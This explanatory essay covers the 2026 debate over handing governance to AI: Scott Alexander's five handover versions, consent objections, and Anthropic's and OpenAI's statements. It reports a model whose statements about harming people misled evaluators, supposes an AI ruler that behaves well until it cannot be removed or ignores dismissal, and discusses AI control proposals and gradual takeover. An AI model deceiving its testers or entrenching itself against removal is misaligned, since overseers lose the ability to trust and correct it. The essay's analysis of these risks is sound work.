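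The idea set off a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recalls talking, soon after she moved to San Francisco, with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, wasn't his preferred outcome, but he couldn't see where else humanity would go once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

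Handing decisions to AI goes much further than letting a machine do a job. A woman in a driverless taxi has delegated the driving, but she picks the destination and can get out and walk. In a handover, AI also picks the destination or decides whether she may get out. Asking the taxi to take her somewhere she would enjoy falls between the two. Supporters of handover often bring up driverless cars, according to the Axios report *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). They say that once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less. That is a good argument for delegating the driving, but a car's safety record doesn't show that AI should decide where she goes.

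### The case for handover

Scott Alexander defended handover in an October 2026 post called "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter *AI* that Alexander separates handover from what he calls successionism. Successionists in his sense want AI to rule the Earth even if it overrides human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think these may be best served by giving control to aligned AIs, meaning AIs that want what is good for us. A complete handover would still be succession in the broad sense.

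One can defend a handover by thinking of the state as a service provider. It keeps the streets safe, settles disputes and pays pensions, and if machines could do all this better, it is hard to see why its staff must be human. Voters already leave many decisions to people they didn't elect, such as judges and central bankers.

But a government also decides which services to provide and who pays for them. Suppose a town could shorten everyone's drive to work by ten minutes by building a road over its allotments. Even if an AI could forecast the traffic perfectly, the town would still have to decide how much it cared about the allotments. People also can't cancel a contract with a provider that controls the police the way they can leave a bank they dislike.

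In his most ambitious claim, Alexander says that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo wonders how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. The UK tests of Claude Mythos 5 show why this is a serious difficulty, since the model's statements about harming people were a poor guide to its behavior.

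Some people doubt that even a well-intentioned AI could judge well. An essay in Forethought's newsletter favours handing off to AIs that reflect on morality. One reader replied that he wouldn't trust the moral reasoning of something that has no body and doesn't risk extinction, just as he wouldn't trust someone who had spent his life in an affluent bubble. Another reader answered that people's intuitions about what is at stake are notoriously unreliable. Having a body may not be essential, since a rich judge can learn what eviction does to a family by listening to enough tenants, but we would still want evidence that the AI had learned such things.

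If the AI were fully aligned, it might decline to govern. Anyone who thinks people are better off governing themselves should expect a perfectly benevolent AI to agree and give the power back. So the prompt needn't lead to AI rule, but it does let the AI decide whether people govern themselves.

### Five versions, from limited to total

Alexander describes five versions of handover, which Parekh lists in order of how much control people give up: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist" recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and several times forced out elected governments before letting civilians rule again. The table is based on the usual political meanings of all five names, so it explains the labels better than the details of Alexander's versions.

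| Version | What the AI would do | What people would still decide | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Guard the constitution and step in when politicians endanger it | Ordinary politics, most of the time | Only if the guardian allowed it |
| President Claude | Run the executive | Laws, budgets and who holds the office next | Yes, at an election, if the AI accepts the result |
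| Parliament of Angels | Make the laws, as an assembly of many AIs | Perhaps which AIs sit in it | Yes, if people choose the members |
| Night Watchman | Prevent violence and catastrophe, and leave the rest alone | Nearly everything about how they live | Probably not, since it would have to stop anyone from building a rival |
| God | Arrange the world as it thinks best | Whatever it leaves to them | Only if it agreed |

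On this reading, how much an AI decides is separate from how easily people can remove it. A night watchman would interfere with daily life much less than a president, but voters could dismiss the president.

The ability to remove an AI government should matter even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose human government is worth 1, good AI government is worth 1.5, and bad AI government that nobody can remove is worth 0. A permanent handover is then worth the risk only if the AI has more than a two in three chance of being good. If people could instead dismiss a bad AI after one term, and the damage left them with 0.9, a chance of more than one in six would be enough.

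However, the right to dismiss an AI is worth little if the AI can ignore it. Dean Ball of OpenAI opens *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which launched a blog about how free societies should adapt to AI, with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers", or written limits, are enough to hold back power. An AI president that directed the police and counted the votes would leave office only if it chose to. It could also behave well until nobody could remove it, so voters could learn little from its first term about how it would behave later.

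### "AI 2040"

Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. Several prominent members of the AI safety community wrote the proposal. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes what appears to be the same plan. The United States would make a deal with China, and the world's major sources of computing power would be monitored. Each side could destroy the other's computers if the other cheated. Superintelligence would still be expected by 2040, with vast economic growth before then. One journalist summed up the plan as slowing everything down. Mowshowitz thinks this summary is easy to misread, because life would still change extremely fast.

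Daniel Kokotajlo, speaking for the group behind the plan, said it was good to recommend what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. The delay would be valuable to anyone who thinks that AI may one day deserve power but doesn't yet, because it would give researchers years to learn how to check whether it does. It wouldn't help people who would object to giving AI power even if it passed every check. While the deal lasted, governments would be able to stop the machines. A full handover would require them to give up that ability, and a wise plan would specify who makes that decision and how.

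### Teslo and Zhou on consent

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or where most of humanity would get to consent. Polls suggest that most people want AI to stay under human control, but her point would hold even if public opinion changed, because people in a democracy keep renewing their consent. If a majority voted for an irreversible handover in 2035, a girl born in 2036 would never have a say in it. She wouldn't have agreed to her country's existing constitution either, but she could campaign to amend it.

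Teslo also worries that people would have no way to be useful to one another. This seems a fair worry about automation, but whether people have jobs is a separate question from whether AI governs them, since jobs could disappear under full human self-government or remain plentiful under an AI president.

Jack Despain Zhou had long stayed out of arguments about AI, but he changed his mind shortly before his daughter was born. His first words for the record on the subject, in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), were "I do not consent." His main argument is that every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills competing for control. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that an AI could work out what humanity would want if we knew more and thought longer, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named our coherent extrapolated volition. Zhou thinks nobody has one. If he is right, there is no single thing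 that humanity wants, so no AI can be fully aligned with it and Alexander's condition for a godlike ruler can never hold.

A supporter of handover can answer that governments have never needed everyone to want the same thing, only a fair way to settle disagreements, and that an AI might run such a process very well. Zhou would reply that a permanent settlement creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it. Under a godlike ruler, they could not hope to win the next election, only that the ruler changes its mind. So his argument is good against a godlike ruler but much weaker against an assembly of AIs that voters could replace.

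Zhou also says that no good outcome is possible when anyone takes absolute power, and that includes humans. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would keep humans in control, but perhaps only a dozen of them. Handoverists can reasonably ask whether the rest of us would be better off under those dozen than under a kind machine. People who oppose handover because they want humanity to govern itself also need to oppose rule by a few people.

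### Ball on the "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, disputes the belief that handover is inevitable. He set out his view in a Harvard lecture, which he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. The consensus is that AI will surpass us and increasingly run governments and companies. In the lecture, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he told the audience.

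Ball's evidence is that adherents of the consensus have made poor predictions so far. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he argued, they would have expected far more unemployment and a far greater loss of human power than there has been. This suggests that new AI abilities take longer to displace people than many expected. But the delay may be partly because people are still better at some of the work, so it is less reassuring about systems that surpass people at everything. Ball conceded that he might be wrong. If autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, he said, much of what liberalism rests on might have to "go out the window".

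### Is governing ourselves good in itself?

Zhou mentions a friend who asked Claude to optimise a speedrun, an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible. The friend had never run that game, but after a couple of days of prompting he had a world record. It is unclear what he gained, because the point of a speedrun is mostly in working it out. A robot that mends a leaking pipe doesn't raise this doubt, because people just want the pipe fixed. People who disagree about handing decisions to AI often disagree about whether governing is valuable partly for the work itself, like speedrunning, or only for its results, like plumbing.

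Two imaginary islands have the same laws, taxes and schools. On one, the residents debate these things and vote. On the other, an AI predicts exactly how the residents would have voted and acts accordingly. If self-government matters only for its results, the islands are equally well governed, yet many people would rather live on the one where people vote.

Some of their reasons are still about results. John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that even a perfectly good despot would be bad for his subjects, because people who have no say in public affairs stop thinking about them and become passive. The voting islanders can also correct a mistake without anyone's permission. But even if the AI never made mistakes, and ran debating clubs that kept its islanders as lively as their neighbours, something would still seem to be missing, because its islanders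 would not have made their own laws.

The philosopher Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which holds that a slave with a kind master isn't free, because he lives as he likes only while the master allows it. By that standard, a godlike AI would leave people unfree even if it never overruled them. Someone who favors handing decisions to AI could reply that this idea suits human masters, whose moods change, and that an AI we knew would never interfere is more like the weather than a master. That would be a good reply if the AI had promised to leave us alone, but Alexander invites it in his prompt to do as it sees fit.

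Even if self-government has this kind of value, it can't outweigh everything. Nearly five million children under five die every year. If AI rule were the only way to save them, most parents would probably vote for it, and it would be hard to blame them. But it is hard to see why it would be the only way. AI could design the vaccines and plan the deliveries while elected governments decided what to buy. Anyone who argues for handover based on results has to name a benefit that people can get only by giving up the final say.

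An AI with the final say might end war between great powers, which have never managed to bind themselves to peace for long, or stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI. The Night Watchman looks better suited to these tasks than the God does, since neither task requires an AI to choose people's schools. It would still need enough power to defeat every government on Earth, and people would have to trust it to use that power only for these tasks.

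### What Anthropic and OpenAI say

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told Axios of a consensus among some employees that humans will hand over authority, and in many cases should. That wording leaves the number of employees unclear. A company spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often publicly supported keeping humans in control, and that the company trains its models to leave human oversight intact.

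The report also quoted a slide, several years old and made public through litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase is ambiguous because it makes the god sound like both a ruler and a prisoner.

Amodei had earlier said that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he suggested that in one possible economy AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in humans, and that these judgements could derive from human values. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this to parents who look after their children's material needs and decide how to reward or punish them, but notes that Amodei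 acknowledged deep uncertainty about the idea.

Amodei replied to Axios the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed people should surrender human free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. A dictator may decide faster, but that doesn't justify giving up self-determination. Axios said it stood by its report.

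Anthropic's CEO opposes giving governance to AI, but he distinguished it from particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that automating such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, for instance to limit job losses, and he was wary of letting AI develop more powerful AI without meaningful human supervision. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

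In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh mentions one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". This doesn't show that Brown wants one, or that Amodei does. Mowshowitz found that Amodei's denial matched his other public statements. The passage about the economy is the hardest to reconcile with the denial, since deciding what to reward in people looks more like governing than like designing a drug. It is reasonable to infer that Amodei has taken something close to handover seriously, but the passage isn't good evidence that he is lying about what he wants.

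On 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that control over the future is both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI：人们必须继续掌控未来* (2026). The company also calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Earlier that month, Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

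The statement proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and says developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits. Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right if a company can raise its own limits whenever it has a better model ready, but the limits could be very strict if an outside body had to approve each increase.

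Downes says the statement refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. This is precise and hard to argue with, but it measures prediction rather than power. Two models with the same score could differ enormously in what they could do to a bank, depending on the tools they had and what their developers had trained them to do next.

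Anthropic and OpenAI state similar positions. Both reject government by AI and say that safeguards should come first, though both are automating more and more work. Each also gains from looking like the responsible one, particularly in a week when Anthropic had just gone public and OpenAI was its main rival.

### Do the critics have a better plan?

Mowshowitz (2026) doesn't want a handover either. But in *Being Against Handoverism*, published on 4 December, he says he thinks every alternative he has heard, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. He says most AI companies know that handover is deeply unpopular and have nothing better to offer, so they talk about democracy and hope that someone will find a solution.

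Competition causes the instability. Suppose two firms each have an AI that makes far better decisions than their managers. One firm requires a person to approve every important decision, and the other doesn't. If the approvals take a day and usually make the decision slightly worse, the first firm will lose customers until it drops the rule or closes. Armies face the same pressure, with higher stakes.

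In one of the fuller answers, the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI to monitor and control AI, and keeping aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones can never endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type, but points out that the plan needs a cap on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one. Barak himself says that people will quickly lose control if the present course continues.

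Others have offered views or partial measures rather than a plan. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, has disavowed the silent consensus. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated, so that officials have warning of a handoff. Parekh expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people instead of one or two AIs running things. That would make a single dramatic handover less likely, but the firm with the slow approvals would still face pressure from its many competitors.

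Mowshowitz's objection is strong, but his exception has the same weakness. A ban on superintelligence would also be unstable, because whoever broke it could gain a great deal. Someone would have to monitor the world's computing power to enforce it, and whoever could do that could presumably also limit how far AI surpasses people. A strict enough limit would amount to not building superintelligence, at least for a while. So the critics could propose such a limit if they are willing to enforce it, though they would have to give up some of the cures and wealth they promise.

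### Losing control without deciding to

People might also lose control without anyone choosing a handover. Altman described a scenario in which "the models kind of accidentally take over the world" (The Washington Times, 2025). In his example, society comes to rely on systems it can't understand, and a president who can't do better than the AI starts taking its advice on everything. This happens without anyone being malevolent or any machine rebelling. The historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly fears that in five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

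Taking good advice is reasonable each time, which makes the process hard to resist. Suppose a minister has to answer a long series of yes-or-no questions. She gets 90 per cent of them right, her AI adviser gets 99 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and the chance that the AI is the one who is right is then

(0.99 × 0.10) ÷ (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.099 ÷ 0.108,

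or about 92 per cent. Whenever she overrules it, she will be wrong eleven times out of twelve. A conscientious minister would soon stop, and although she would still have the legal power to say no, she would have no good occasion to use it.

The sum assumes that each question has a right answer that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. That is true of whether a new road will shorten journeys, but not of whether to build it over the allotments. The minister could defer to the AI on the first kind of question and decide the second herself. In practice, though, she gets both in one report, and whoever wrote it has already chosen which options to mention and which costs to count. This is the main difficulty with Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance. Estimating costs, drafting bills and answering letters from voters are all tasks, and a government that automated all of them might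 have little governing left to do.

When voters lose power, it may go to other people rather than to machines. According to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, lawmakers give up their own power to party leaders or powerful interest groups if their offices use AI mainly to turn those groups' wishes into policy. They gain influence if they use it to hear from more voters and argue for them better. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but terrible case in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy enough to break democratic institutions. He also thinks that AI could create abundance and unprecedented freedom.

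Companies that build AI also face pressure to hand decisions to it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle. But he thinks betting on the machines has been the best predictor of success for decades, and that organisations end up accelerating AI and giving more of themselves to it, whatever they intended. Teslo told The New York Times that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

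The right to take a job back is no use to people who have forgotten how to do it. For this reason, airlines have pilots fly by hand from time to time, even though the autopilot is usually smoother. A finance ministry could do the same by drawing up one budget every few years without AI. The result would probably be worse than the AI's, and voters might resent paying for it. But if the officials couldn't do it at all, they would learn that they had already handed the job over.
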